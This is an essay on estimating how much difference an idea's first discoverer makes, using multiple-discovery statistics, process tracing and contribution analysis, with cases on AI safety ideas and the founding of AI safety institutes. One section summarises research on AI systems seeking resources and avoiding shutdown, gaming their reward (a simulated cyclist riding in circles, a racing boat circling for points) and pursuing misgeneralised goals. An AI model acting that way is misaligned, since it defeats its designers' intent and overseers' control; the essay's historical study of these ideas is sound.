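Studies that start from all the work in a field, instead of from known multiples, find much lower rates. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews several. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 63% said somebody had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had happened on their current project. Assuming respondents were halfway through their projects on average, Clancy puts the risk at about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, where researchers deposit nearly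 every protein model in a shared database before publication, more than one team worked independently on 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected at most 0.02% of US patents.

*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* reports a much higher rate of duplication among 190 historically important inventions from 1800 to 1970. More than one person or team worked on 105 of them, and 72 had more than one success or near-success. Importance probably explains much of the gap. Clancy cites evidence that the most popular group of proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. When people can see that an idea will matter, many look for it. When an idea's importance becomes clear only later, fewer people are in a position to find it if the first discoverer doesn't. This may describe AI safety in the early 2000s, when few researchers took the subject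 seriously.

### What counts as the same discovery

These rates also depend on how similar two discoveries have to be to count as the same. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, examined twelve people who shared credit for the conservation of energy in the nineteenth century. He concluded that they had found different parts of the idea and looked like co-discoverers only to later scientists who knew the finished theory. Mathematics offers clearer cases because a theorem has an exact statement. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives the example of Cook's theorem. Stephen Cook in Canada and Leonid Levin in the Soviet Union both proved versions of it in the early 1970s.

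Li and colleagues count papers as multiple discoveries if they displace the same older work, meaning that later researchers cite the new paper and stop citing the old one. Alonzo Church and Alan Turing meet this definition because both reformulated Kurt Gödel's results in the 1930s. The method can search millions of papers, but two papers can displace the same predecessor by answering different questions. It also can't establish that discoveries were independent. Li and colleagues describe Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independently proposing the double helix in 1953, although James Watson and Francis Crick had used Franklin's X-ray data to build their model.

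Counting papers can also inflate the number of multiples because the same authors may present one finding in several publications. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) classifies 64 of the 80 physics papers it checked as simultaneous discoveries, but only 34 of these were independent. The other 30 were cases of the same authors publishing a finding more than once. The management scholar Michaël Bikard looks instead for "paper twins", pairs of papers that other scientists habitually cite together, though he warns in INSEAD Knowledge that some twins are more alike than others.

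*How Common Is Multiple Invention?* distinguishes between describing an invention, seriously trying to make it, and succeeding. Julius Lilienfeld patented an idea for a transistor in 1926, but he probably never built one, and it almost certainly wouldn't have worked with the materials of the time. His patent suggests that somebody else would have thought of the transistor without Bell Labs, but not that anybody else would have made a working one as soon. Similarly, an early warning about AI and a proposal that a regulator could adopt may express the same concern but be different achievements.

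### The rediscovery rate

A simple model can estimate how much sooner an idea appeared because of its first author. Suppose that, without the first author, other people would reach the idea at a constant rate of r per year. They would take 1/r years on average, which is the expected time gained from the first author's work. The chance that nobody else reaches the idea within t years is exp(−rt).

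With r = 0.5, the first author brings the idea forward by two years on average. Suppose a government will make a decision in three years and can use the idea only if somebody has proposed it by then. The first author is necessary only if nobody else would have proposed it in that time, which has a probability of exp(−1.5), or 22%. The average gain before the deadline is (1 − exp(−rt))/r with t = 3, or about 1.6 years, because delays beyond the deadline don't count.

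Clancy makes a similar calculation from the measured rates. If an unpublished idea has a 2–3% chance of rediscovery each year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will find it in the next twenty years. With an annual chance of 10%, which Clancy suggests might apply to important ideas, the chance that nobody will find it falls to 12%. The average wait is 33 to 50 years at the lower rates and ten years at the higher one. An idea with r = 0.5 has many more people close to finding it than an idea at any of these rates.

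Usually nobody knows r, and using a best guess can badly understate the expected gain. Suppose an idea is equally likely to have a rate of 1 or 0.05 per year. The expected gain is the average of one year and twenty years, or 10.5 years, whereas using the average rate of 0.525 gives about 1.9 years. Most of the expected gain comes from the possibility that nobody else was close to finding the idea.

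The rate can also change. An AI safety idea from 2015 might have had a rate of 0.05 a year for seven years, because few people were looking for it, and then a rate of 1 after ChatGPT drew many more people into the subject. The expected gain would be about 6.6 years, compared with twenty if the field had stayed small. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how ChatGPT could have shortened the field's early head start.

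### How publication hides rediscoveries

Once an idea is public, the people most likely to rediscover it tend to read about it and work on something else. An analyst who later finds no independent rediscovery may therefore wrongly conclude that nobody else was close.

Suppose r = 0.5 and three months pass between an author having an idea and other researchers hearing about it. The chance that somebody else reaches it independently in that time is 1 − exp(−0.125), or about 12%. The other 88% of such ideas will appear to have a single discoverer, even though somebody else would have found them two years later on average.

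A better way to estimate the rate of independent rediscovery is to divide the number of rediscoveries by the time during which they could have happened. If forty ideas each stayed private for three months, the total is ten years, and five rediscoveries would imply a rate of 0.5 per idea per year. Counting the five years after each publication instead would make the total 200 years and the rate 0.025, which is twenty times too low.

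Researchers have disagreed about whether this effect is visible in historical data. Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner proposed that communication between scientists makes them less likely to repeat a discovery. Simonton replied that their model implies the number of discoverers should vary less from case to case than a simple Poisson distribution predicts, but that it actually varies slightly more. However, if some problems attract far more people than others, this would increase the variation and could hide the effect of communication.

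Wars and political divisions also let us study what happens when news of a discovery does not travel. Clancy describes how the Cold War partly separated Soviet mathematicians from American ones. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis spent twenty years asking colleagues about a problem that had stumped him, then learned that Soviet researchers had done a lot of work on similar problems. This suggests that some useful ideas go decades without being rediscovered. But the most important results may have crossed the border or been discovered independently on both sides.

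### The "Leading the parade" argument

*Leading The Parade*, an essay on the rationalist forum LessWrong, compares many famous scientists to the person at the front of a marching band, who seems to choose the route but would soon be ignored if he turned down a side street. Its main example is calculus. Leibniz would have developed it without Newton, and since two people found it, others were probably close. The essay concludes that fame is a poor guide to counterfactual effect, and that most major discoveries would have come fairly soon anyway.

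The case of calculus is less clear than it looks. Newton worked out his methods in the mid-1660s and Leibniz reached his about ten years later, so discoveries made "around the same time" can be separated by a delay that could matter a great deal. We can measure this gap because Newton did not publish during that decade, but for the same reason most mathematicians gained little from his being early. Leibniz's work shows that Newton was replaceable, but not that both men were. Perhaps only five people alive could have developed calculus, and without these two the wait might have been long.

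The essay extends the argument to politics. Many countries abolished slavery within a few decades of one another, and the essay takes this as a sign that particular campaigns made little difference. That inference holds only if the campaigns were mostly independent. But British and American abolitionists wrote to one another and borrowed each other's arguments, so a campaigner in one country may have affected the law in another.

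The essay's main exception is Claude Shannon, who published the theory of information in 1948. He showed that engineers can measure any message in bits, and that any channel has a maximum rate at which it can carry them reliably. Harry Nyquist and Ralph Hartley had laid some foundations twenty years earlier, but nobody had used them to reach Shannon's main results. *Examples of highly counterfactual discoveries* puts Shannon first among its candidates for discoveries that nobody else was close to making.

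Some critics argue that the problem Shannon solved, how to send messages reliably despite errors, had only just become pressing. A telegraph operator can guess the right word when one letter is wrong, but one wrong letter can make an encrypted message unreadable. Shannon worked on wartime cryptography and had early access to computing machines, so he may have been among the first people with a reason to solve the problem. Turing had also devised a logarithmic unit of evidence, which resembles part of Shannon's theory.

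Shannon's defenders reply that noisy telegraph lines and codes existed long before the 1940s, and that engineers had assumed different kinds of message needed different equipment. They argue that few people were looking for a general theory because few saw that one was possible. They also point out that Richard Hamming, who invented the first efficient error-correcting code soon afterwards, shared an office with Shannon. Shannon may plausibly have influenced him, though it may also be that Bell Labs had put two capable people near the same problem. The defenders have the better case on the theory itself, since nobody has identified anyone else who discovered it, but the critics are more persuasive on the practical codes, which engineers with digital computers might have found by trial and error.

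### Three ideas from AI safety

An analyst applying this reasoning to AI safety has to check who published when, whom they cited and whether they knew each other, because similar ideas are often the same idea under a new name.

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources and avoiding being switched off. In 2003 Nick Bostrom described an AI that turns the Earth into paperclip factories. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro gave a general argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced systems would protect themselves and gather resources. Bostrom named the "instrumental convergence thesis" in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) and credited Omohundro's papers as pioneering. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version for certain idealised decision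 problems.

The 2012 and 2021 papers are developments of the earlier work, which they cite. It is doubtful that Omohundro reached the idea independently, because in 2007 he had spoken at a conference run by the Singularity Institute, which Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded and where people already discussed such dangers. The best candidate for an independent discovery is an example that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's AI textbook attributes to Marvin Minsky, in which a program takes over the Earth's resources to solve a mathematical problem. The textbook doesn't date the example, so it can't be used to estimate how often the idea is rediscovered, but it suggests that the basic idea could occur to people outside the small group that developed it.

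Specification gaming is a much stronger case of multiple discovery. It happens when a system satisfies the literal wording of its objective without doing what its designers wanted. The mathematician Norbert Wiener warned about this in 1960, and in the 1970s the economist Charles Goodhart and the psychologist Donald Campbell separately described how measures fail once people are judged by them. Programmers also kept running into it. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm reported that a simulated cyclist, rewarded for moving towards a goal but not penalised for moving away, rode in circles. In 2016 OpenAI researchers described a boat in a racing game that circled to collect points instead of finishing the race.

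These programmers did not need to read Wiener to notice that something had gone wrong, so their observations are good evidence of independent rediscovery, unlike the later terminology. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) discussed much the same failure under the name "reward hacking", and Victoria Krakovna's 2018 list of examples called it "specification gaming". Although the second term was mostly a new name for the same problem, the list also gathered scattered stories that readers might otherwise have dismissed as isolated bugs.

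Inner misalignment is harder to classify. *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, considered a trained model that itself searches for ways to achieve a goal. Training might give the model a different goal from the one its designers rewarded, even if they had specified the reward perfectly. In 2021 Jack Koch, Lauro Langosco and colleagues tested for a related failure by training a video game agent on levels where a coin was always at the far end, then moving the coin. The agent often ran past the coin to the end of the level. They first called this a failure of "objective robustness" and later "goal misgeneralization", a term that Rohin Shah and colleagues at DeepMind also used in 2022.

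The two later groups cited Hubinger and colleagues, so their work was not independent, but they added experiments and a definition that covers systems that pursue the wrong goal in a new situation, whether or not they carry out an internal search. Meanwhile, researchers with no particular interest in AI takeover had found that image classifiers sometimes identify cows by the grass behind them, a failure known as shortcut learning. Several groups therefore discovered that models can learn the wrong rule from good training data, but the shortcut learning work is much weaker evidence that others were close to the idea that a model might acquire a goal of its own and competently pursue it.

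### What a discoverer can add

Specification gaming would matter just as much if a hundred people had discovered it, because engineers have to deal with it whoever noticed it first. Frequent rediscovery may even be a sign that the problem is serious, but it reduces the difference that each discoverer made. Suppose an idea is worth 100 units a year for thirty years, or 3,000 units in total. At a rediscovery rate of 0.5 a year, someone else would have found it about two years later on average, so its first discoverer adds about 200 units.

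Being two years early can still be valuable if researchers use the time to train students, run experiments and find mistakes before a government has to decide. An early author can also influence later work by choosing the terms and examples that others adopt. Li and colleagues suggest that science could have advanced with Church's framework in place of Turing's, but the details of computer science might have been different.

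A later author may contribute more than the first by stating the idea better. The AI drives Omohundro described became easier to debate once Bostrom presented them as a named thesis and listed the goals in question. Turner and colleagues then made some of the assumptions precise enough for others to check. Evaluating these contributions requires asking how long a comparable formulation would have taken to appear without them, which is a different question from how soon someone else would have had the basic idea.

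A repeated discovery can also succeed where the original went unnoticed. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, but most biologists ignored them until others obtained similar results in 1900. Merton argues that repeated discoveries are not necessarily superfluous, because each gives an idea another chance of entering general use. An adviser who repeats a published proposal to the right official may therefore have a large effect without contributing a new idea. The adviser may even have reached the proposal independently if it is a round number.

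## Process tracing

Process tracing is a way to find out whether officials copied a proposal, found it elsewhere or thought of it themselves. An investigator tests rival explanations of a single case against evidence about the steps between cause and outcome. Bennett and Checkel, in *Process Tracing*, illustrate this with fifty dominoes that once stood in a row and now lie flat. The first domino may have knocked down the rest, or somebody may have bumped the table. The first and last dominoes alone can't show which happened, but the positions of the others might, and so might a witness who heard them fall one after another.

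The political scientists Derek Beach and Rasmus Pedersen distinguish three uses of process tracing: testing a theory, building one, and explaining a particular outcome. Studies of who influenced a law usually aim to explain an outcome, and they combine the other two uses to do so. The investigator reads about the case until some explanations look plausible, then tests them against evidence they were not based on.

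### From explanations to traces

The investigator starts by writing down specific rival explanations. Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, give the example of a suspect's glove found at a murder scene. The glove is strong evidence if the only other suspect is a stranger, but it proves little if the only other suspect is the owner's bitter former spouse, who could have planted it. How surprising the glove would be if its owner were innocent depends on who else might be guilty.

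If a think tank's memo did not persuade an official, the official may have already decided, a colleague may have made the same suggestion, or a company may have lobbied for it. Bennett and Checkel recommend collecting explanations from participants, journalists and regional specialists as well as from academic theory, and being equally tough on every explanation.

The researcher then lists the steps that each explanation implies. If the memo persuaded the official, it must have reached the office before the decision, somebody must have read it, and the official's plans must have changed afterwards. If the official had already decided, an earlier plan should contain the rule. Each step should leave traces, such as a calendar entry, an email, or drafts with different wording. A trace helps only if it is more likely under one explanation than the other. Public praise for the memo would be weak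 evidence, because the official might offer it out of politeness under either explanation.

The investigator should make these predictions before searching, because it is easy to fit a story to whatever turns up. The investigator then updates their confidence in each explanation according to how strongly each trace favours it over the others.

### The four tests

The likelihood ratio is how many times as probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation as under its rival. Suppose a trace has probability p under the explanation and q under the rival. Finding it multiplies the odds on the explanation by p/q, and searching properly without finding it multiplies them by (1 − p)/(1 − q).

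Stephen Van Evera, another political scientist, named four tests according to whether an explanation makes a trace nearly certain and whether a rival could also account for it. With some invented probabilities, they look like this:

| Test | p | q | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw-in-the-wind | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1.96 | 0.04 |
| Smoking-gun | 0.30 | 0.02 | 15 | 0.71 |
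| Doubly decisive | 0.98 | 0.02 | 49 | 0.02 |

Van Evera's example of a hoop test is whether the accused was in the state on the day of the murder. Failing it almost clears the accused, but passing it is only weak evidence of guilt because millions of other people were there too. A smoking gun in a suspect's hand is strong evidence of guilt, but its absence is weak evidence of innocence because murderers hide their guns. A bank camera's recording of the robbers' faces is doubly decisive because it shows who is guilty and clears everyone else. A straw in the wind shifts the odds only slightly either way, although several independent straws can add up.

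The same clue can serve as different tests, depending on what the investigator assumes. *Understanding Process Tracing* (Collier, 2011) uses the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer is found with his skull shattered. One suspect seems too timid for such violence. An investigator who was certain that timid people never kill would treat this as a failed hoop test and drop him, while a more cautious one would treat it as a straw in the wind. Holmes eventually rules out the human suspects and concludes that the horse kicked the trainer. Such elimination works only if the list of suspects is complete, and most investigators would not have thought to include the horse.

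Fairfield and Charman prefer to drop the labels and estimate the ratios directly, because the strength of evidence varies by degree and depends on the rival explanation. Their main example is a Chilean reform of 2005 that abolished a tax break for the rich. Fairfield's explanation is that the right-wing opposition gave in after the president publicly linked the tax break to inequality during an election campaign. Officials told her that the government had considered abolishing it several times before but had dropped the idea each time because the right resisted. Fairfield and Charman judge that this evidence favours her explanation by 1,000 to 1 over the theory that Chile's consensual institutions produced the agreement, since those institutions had not changed. They judge that it favours her explanation by only 2 to 1 over the theory that the right's wealthy supporters no longer had much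 to lose.

### A worked example

Suppose an investigator initially puts the odds that a memo persuaded an official at 1 to 3, a probability of 25%. The rival explanation is that the official had already decided. The official's calendar shows a meeting with the people who wrote the memo shortly before the drafting began. The investigator gives this a probability of 0.9 if the memo was persuasive and 0.6 if it wasn't, because officials meet many think tanks. The ratio of these probabilities is 1.5, so the odds rise to 1/3 × 1.5 = 0.5, a probability of 33%. If a complete calendar had shown no meeting, the ratio would have been 0.1/0.4 = 0.25 and the odds would have fallen to 1 to 12.

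The investigator then finds an email in which the official tells the think tank that the memo changed the plan. Most officials would not put this in writing even if it were true, so the probability of finding such an email is 0.3 if the memo persuaded the official. It is 0.02 if the official had already decided. The likelihood ratio is 15, so the odds that the memo was persuasive become 0.5 × 15 = 7.5, a probability of 88%.

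This multiplication is correct only if knowing about the meeting doesn't change the email's probabilities. Suppose instead that both items came from the think tank, which had searched three years of correspondence for evidence to show its donors. Even if the memo had changed nothing, such a search might well turn up one email in which a polite official exaggerated its effect. Since the think tank has already supplied one favourable item, a second is less surprising. The investigator might now give the email a probability of 0.4 if the memo was persuasive and 0.2 if it wasn't. The ratio falls from 15 to 2, and the final odds are 1 to 1, which is a probability of 50% rather than the 88% obtained by treating the items as independent.

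Chile's former president and a finance ministry official both credited the public appeal about inequality, but they had probably discussed it and reached a shared view, so Fairfield and Charman counted their statements as one piece of evidence. An investigator might count a newspaper story and a later interview as separate evidence without realising that the interviewee had read the story.

### The origin of China's AI safety association

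The China AI Safety and Development Association, or CnAISDA, debuted in February 2025 at the Paris AI Action Summit, a meeting of governments, companies and researchers. An official list of summit events called it "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute", according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* The most detailed account of its origin is *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. It draws on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and party documents.

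According to them, some Chinese scientists had worried about catastrophic risks from AI since the late 2010s. In 2023 several signed international statements about the danger, and in November China took part in the summit at Bletchley Park in England, where Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes. Chinese experts spoke in favour of a Chinese institute at a Beijing conference in June 2024. Over the following months rival groups in Beijing and Shanghai seemed to compete for the role. The association that eventually formed was a coalition that included Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and research groups under the industry ministry.

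Singer and colleagues call this a significant victory for "policy entrepreneurs", well-connected people who promote a policy. They also think the government probably backed the association mainly because it wanted to take part in global discussions. An idea, a group of people and several institutions were all involved, so researchers need evidence that would distinguish the influence of each from that of the others.

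The best evidence that the idea had influence would be an internal government paper that gave the danger of losing control of AI as a reason to create the association, written by someone unconnected to the worried scientists. Singer and colleagues report no such paper. In a July 2024 document, the Communist Party called for oversight systems to ensure AI safety, but Carnegie Endowment (2024) found it unclear what kind of safety the party meant. The official explanation of the document mentioned jobs, privacy and international norms. A senior official in Jiangsu province later wrote a newspaper article calling for research on "frontier safety technology". This is closer to the evidence needed, but the article was about the party's general goal, not the association.

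The association's launch document called for early warnings about AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks, whereas France and India had announced institutes only weeks earlier without discussing loss of control. This suggests that the founders took the idea of such risks seriously. But if they wrote the document themselves, it is not evidence that the idea would have influenced the government without them.

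Establishing the people channel requires evidence that someone's intervention changed an official decision. A record showing that a ministry refused to support an institute until Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, argued for it would be close to a smoking gun. The account identifies several people who could have had such influence, including Fu, the Turing Award-winning computer scientist Andrew Yao, and Xue Lan, an adviser to China's cabinet. All three work at Tsinghua, the association's listed address. Their positions and shared affiliation show that they were well placed to influence the decision, but not that they did.

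The rival bids suggest that no single group was essential. Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. That September, he showed a slide during a speech at the United Nations that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", a literal translation of the association's Chinese name. Either the plan already existed five months before Paris, or the founders later adopted a name that Zeng had used. China might well have created a similar body without Fu or Yao, though perhaps with different members and a different emphasis.

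To trace the influence of institutions, it would help to find an attempt by the same people to create a similar body before foreign institutes existed. If that attempt had failed and a later one succeeded, the foreign institutes would probably explain the difference. Singer and colleagues describe no earlier attempt, but they show that the idea and many of its supporters had been present for years before the effort began, and that it followed the British and American announcements. ChinaTalk's *Where’s China’s AI Safety Institute?* adds that Yao and another AI scientist, Zhang Ya-Qin, publicly argued in July 2024 that China should establish an institute to join the growing international network. Their argument is better evidence of the foreign institutes' influence than timing alone, since ChatGPT had also changed the debate by then. It also means that the foreign institutes had some of their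 effect through Yao and Zhang.

The government's diplomatic ambitions could explain its support without any of the three channels. China had launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative a few weeks before Bletchley. At the time of the Carnegie study, the association had an English-only website, no apparent staff or budget of its own, and few signs of a domestic role, while Britain's institute had over 100 staff and £50 million a year. This arrangement would suit a government that wanted a representative abroad better than one that wanted to find dangerous models at home. According to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), China later launched an international AI organisation based in Shanghai. That fits the same ambition, though a government that wants influence abroad may also fear AI.

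Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit* offers another possibility, that the association was a loose network because the government had not decided on its approach. The lack of staff is equally consistent with indecision and ambition. The English-only website fits ambition somewhat better, because an undecided government would have little reason to address foreigners.

An investigator comparing diplomatic ambition with fear of catastrophe as the government's motive might give an outward-facing body without staff a probability of 0.7 if the motive was ambition and 0.2 if it was fear, a ratio of 3.5 in favour of ambition. The warnings in the launch document favour fear, but perhaps only by 0.9 to 0.6, since a body seeking acceptance from foreign institutes would probably use their vocabulary anyway. Starting from even odds, the investigator would then give ambition a probability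 of 70%. This modest lead concerns only why the government agreed. The scientists may still have created the opportunity and determined what the association said about catastrophic risk.

### Secrecy and overlapping explanations

Nobody outside the Chinese government seems to know which department approved the association. Singer and colleagues suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the country's main economic planning body. If a decisive memo existed, the chance of its becoming public might be only 5%, so failing to find it would multiply the odds that it existed by only 0.95. Bennett and Checkel contrast this kind of search with feeling in a pocket for change, where finding nothing is strong evidence that there is none.

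Secrecy also limits confidence in the explanation that currently looks best. Researchers can partly address this by predicting what the hidden records will show if they are ever released. Checkel did this in a study of how members of small groups in international organisations influenced each other. He based his predictions on interviews and the available documents, and declassified minutes later confirmed them.

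Several explanations can also be true at once. The Chinese government could have wanted a seat at international meetings, feared catastrophe and trusted Fu's advice. The calculation in the worked example needs explanations that exclude each other, but an investigator can create these by listing the combinations. *Understanding Bayesianism* (Bennett, Charman and Fairfield, 2021) gives an example with two murder suspects and three hypotheses: Adam acted alone, Bertrand acted alone, or Bertrand lured the victim to the scene and Adam committed the murder. For motives that vary in strength, Fairfield and Charman suggest a scale of five hypotheses, from mainly one motive through an equal mixture to mainly the other. The boundaries between such hypotheses are hard to define, and adding causes greatly increases the number of combinations.

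Even a clear result would not show how to divide the credit. Strong evidence that Bertrand and Adam acted together, for example, would not show each one's share of responsibility for the murder. Process tracing handles preemption much better, because it can show which of two messages a drafter used. But it cannot show what the drafter would have done without that message unless there is also evidence about the alternatives, such as the rival bids in China.

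### The dispute over numbers

Investigators disagree about whether to put numbers on these judgements. Supporters argue that anyone who draws a conclusion from evidence is already making assumptions about probability, and that numbers make those assumptions visible. For example, somebody whose confidence in an explanation rises from 40% to 95% must think the evidence was about 28 times as likely if the explanation was true as if it was false. If that ratio seems too high, so is the 95%. Numbers also make rival explanations harder to ignore, because every ratio has to compare the explanation with a rival.

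Beach and Pedersen have objected that explicit calculation is impractical and gives a false sense of precision. A doctor can estimate a test's error rate from thousands of patients, but a researcher interpreting an official's email has no comparable set of cases. Fairfield and Charman share some of these doubts, although they developed a detailed version of the method. Their analysis of the Chilean reform was longer than Fairfield's original article, which also covered three other cases. They found that a day or two of training was not enough, and that students' reasoning could get worse before it improved. Bennett, Charman and Fairfield were more optimistic in their 2021 article about what the method can do for qualitative research.

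The worked example gives both sides some support. If the probability of the email under the rival explanation were 0.1 instead of 0.02, the final figure would fall from 88% to 60%. If the initial odds were also 1 to 9 instead of 1 to 3, it would fall to 33%. A reasonable person could make any of these assumptions, so the 88% deserves little trust by itself. But the calculation shows that much of the disagreement is about how often this official exaggerates when thanking people, which an investigator could look into by reading the official's emails to other think tanks.

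## Contribution analysis

Contribution analysis is an evaluation method that builds and tests a reasoned account of how an activity helped to produce a result. A think tank that campaigned for a law, for example, can't compare its country with an identical one where it stayed silent, but its board and donors still want to know whether their money helped. John Mayne, who had worked for Canada's Auditor General and Treasury Board, developed the method for organisations in this position. According to *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis* (Nielsen and Lemire, 2026), Mayne introduced the idea in 1999 to make better use of data that programmes were already collecting, and only later offered it as an alternative to studies with a control group.

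### Mayne's six steps

Mayne described six steps in ILAC's *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief for managers of agricultural research. The evaluator starts by choosing a question. An evaluator can often say whether the programme made a difference, but "To what extent has the programme caused the outcome?" may have no meaningful answer when many things influenced the outcome. The evaluator also decides how much confidence the answer needs and checks that the claim is plausible given the programme's size. If two people with a small grant say they changed a national budget, further study may not be worth the cost.

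The second step is to write a theory of change, an account of how the activity should lead to the result, what each link assumes and what could go wrong. A think tank's theory might be that it publishes a paper, officials read it, they change a plan, and a minister turns the plan into law. The link between reading and changing the plan assumes the officials had not already made up their minds. The think tank controls what it publishes and can influence the officials it meets, but it influences the law only indirectly. *Contribution Analysis in Policy Work*, by Kane, Levine and colleagues, adapts the method to American policy campaigns and recommends also writing down rival explanations at this stage.

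In the third step, the evaluator gathers existing evidence about whether the expected results occurred, whether the assumptions held and what other factors had an influence. In the fourth, the evaluator assembles this evidence into a first "contribution story" and looks for weak links, where evidence is scarce, the logic is doubtful or the people involved disagree. The fifth step is to collect new evidence about those links, for example through interviews or surveys, and the sixth is to revise the story. If the story is still weak, the evaluator returns to the fourth step.

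Looking for weak links matters because organisations tend to have the most evidence about the links that least need it. A think tank can easily count its papers and meetings, but it rarely knows why a minister changed course. Finding out takes a lot of work. Nielsen and Lemire quote two experienced evaluators, Thomas Delahais and Jacques Toulemonde, who could not promise a rigorous analysis of more than a few causal questions.

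An evaluator can sometimes safely check only the early links of a causal chain. If a programme has vaccinated children, the evaluator can infer from earlier research on the vaccine that the children are immune. Nobody has comparable evidence that a certain number of briefings will produce a law, so an evaluation of policy work has to examine the later links.

### What a contribution claim asserts

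Mayne's standard for a contribution claim has four parts. The theory of change must be plausible, the organisation must have done what it planned, the expected steps must have followed, and the evaluator must have accounted for other influences. If all four hold, *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (Befani and Mayne, 2014) considers it reasonable to conclude that the activity was an essential part of a "causal package" that was enough, or probably enough, to produce the result. This is Mackie's INUS condition applied to a programme.

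Contribution analysis still relies partly on counterfactuals, although Mayne presented it as an alternative to counterfactual reasoning. Calling an activity essential to a package means that the rest of the package would not have been enough. The evaluator does not have to measure what would have happened without the activity, but still has to make a judgement about it. Most of that judgement falls under the fourth part of the standard. A think tank could publish its paper, brief officials and see the law pass as planned even if the minister had decided to pass it a year earlier. If a second package would also have produced the law, the think tank could have been essential to the first package and still have had no counterfactual effect.

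A contribution claim doesn't include a percentage, though funders often ask for one, because the factors in a package produce the result together, like the bricks and mortar in Lewontin's wall. In *Contribution Analysis and Estimating the Size of Effects*, Ton, Mayne and colleagues (2019) discuss CDC, a British government body that invests in developing countries to attract private money. Private investors may also need a second public lender or a change in tax law before they commit, so it would be unreasonable to credit CDC with everything they invest. An evaluator might still conclude that CDC was the most important financial contributor in a particular country.

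Even a ranking of causal factors depends on what "important" means. In *Assessing the Relative Importance of Causal Factors*, Mayne suggests several measures, including perceived influence, money spent and the size of the obstacle each factor removed. A donor who paid for nearly all of a campaign would rank first by spending, while an unpaid adviser who won over the one reluctant minister might rank first by obstacles removed.

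### Contribution tracing and a campaign in Ghana

Mayne's steps include looking for evidence but not a way to judge its strength. Befani and Mayne therefore applied the tests used in process tracing to each link. Befani and Stedman-Bryce (2017), in *Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation*, developed this into a method called contribution tracing. They argue that explicit criteria for collecting and judging evidence reduce confirmation bias, the tendency to notice only what supports a favoured explanation.

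Testing each link separately also shows how quickly confidence can fall along a chain. If an evaluator is 80% sure of each of five links, and the links are independent, the chance that all five hold is 0.8⁵, or 33%. Raising one link to 99% increases that chance only to 41%. If one link has a 30% chance of holding, the chance that the whole chain holds cannot exceed 30%, however strong the evidence for the other links.

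Befani and Stedman-Bryce used a health campaign in Ghana as their example. Ghanaian organisations and Oxfam wanted the government to replace fees and insurance premiums with free care funded by taxes. According to Oxfam (2011), they launched a critical report on the national insurance scheme on 9 March 2011, and the insurance authority attacked it soon afterwards. The report put the scheme's coverage at just 18% of the population. In *Effectiveness Review*, Stedman-Bryce (2013) evaluated the campaign for Oxfam qualitatively, using process tracing instead of a control group. In a report published by EBA (2021), a Swedish group that studies foreign aid, Barbara Befani recalled that this was the first use of process tracing in development evaluation she knew of.

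The Centre for Development Impact's *Applying Process Tracing in Five Steps* (2015) uses evidence from the evaluation to show how the tests work. One hypothesis was that the campaign had helped Ghanaian organisations work together. This hypothesis would have failed a hoop test if they had already been working together, but there had been little coordinated advocacy for free care before the report came out.

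The evidence that the campaign influenced the government was stronger. MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site, reported that the head of Ghana's delegation told a ministerial conference in Geneva that the report had been "very helpful and prompted us to revise our figures". The government now put insurance coverage at 34% instead of 67%. Centre for Development Impact treats the statement as a smoking gun, because an official would be very unlikely to credit a report that the authority had dismissed unless it had made a difference. The campaign's coordinator was in the room, so politeness may partly explain the statement, but governments don't usually admit out of politeness that they overstated coverage by a factor of two.

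The admission supports the narrow claim that the campaign helped to correct a statistic. The new figure was still almost twice the campaign's own estimate. The admission does not show that the campaign brought Ghana closer to free health care, or that the government would have kept the old figure for long without the campaign. IIED's *Process tracing with Bayesian updating* acknowledges that the method cannot estimate a programme's net effect.

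### The founding of the UK and US AI safety institutes

Britain and the United States announced their AI safety institutes within a week of each other in the autumn of 2023. Suppose the claim is that AI safety researchers helped to create both. A theory of change might have these links:

| Link | Channel | Evidence | Main rival cause | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers develop the idea that outsiders should test advanced models for dangerous abilities | Idea | ARC Evals, later METR, tested GPT-4 before its release in March 2023 | Companies' own testing | Strong |
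| Political leaders hear the warnings | Idea | Leading scientists and company heads signed a public statement on extinction risk in May 2023 | ChatGPT's release | Strong |
| The warnings change government plans | Idea | A British taskforce moved from building AI capacity to studying its dangers | Ministers' ambitions | Moderate in Britain, weak in the US |
| Sympathetic people gain posts in which they can act | People | Ian Hogarth in London, Benjamin Buchanan in Washington | Other appointees might have done the same | Moderate |
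| Safety organisations supply methods and expertise | Institution | ARC Evals and the Center for AI Safety worked with the British taskforce | Universities and companies could have supplied them | Moderate |
| Governments turn the plans into institutes | Institution | Announcements on 26 October and 1 November 2023 | Company commitments and summit diplomacy | Certain that it happened, uncertain why |

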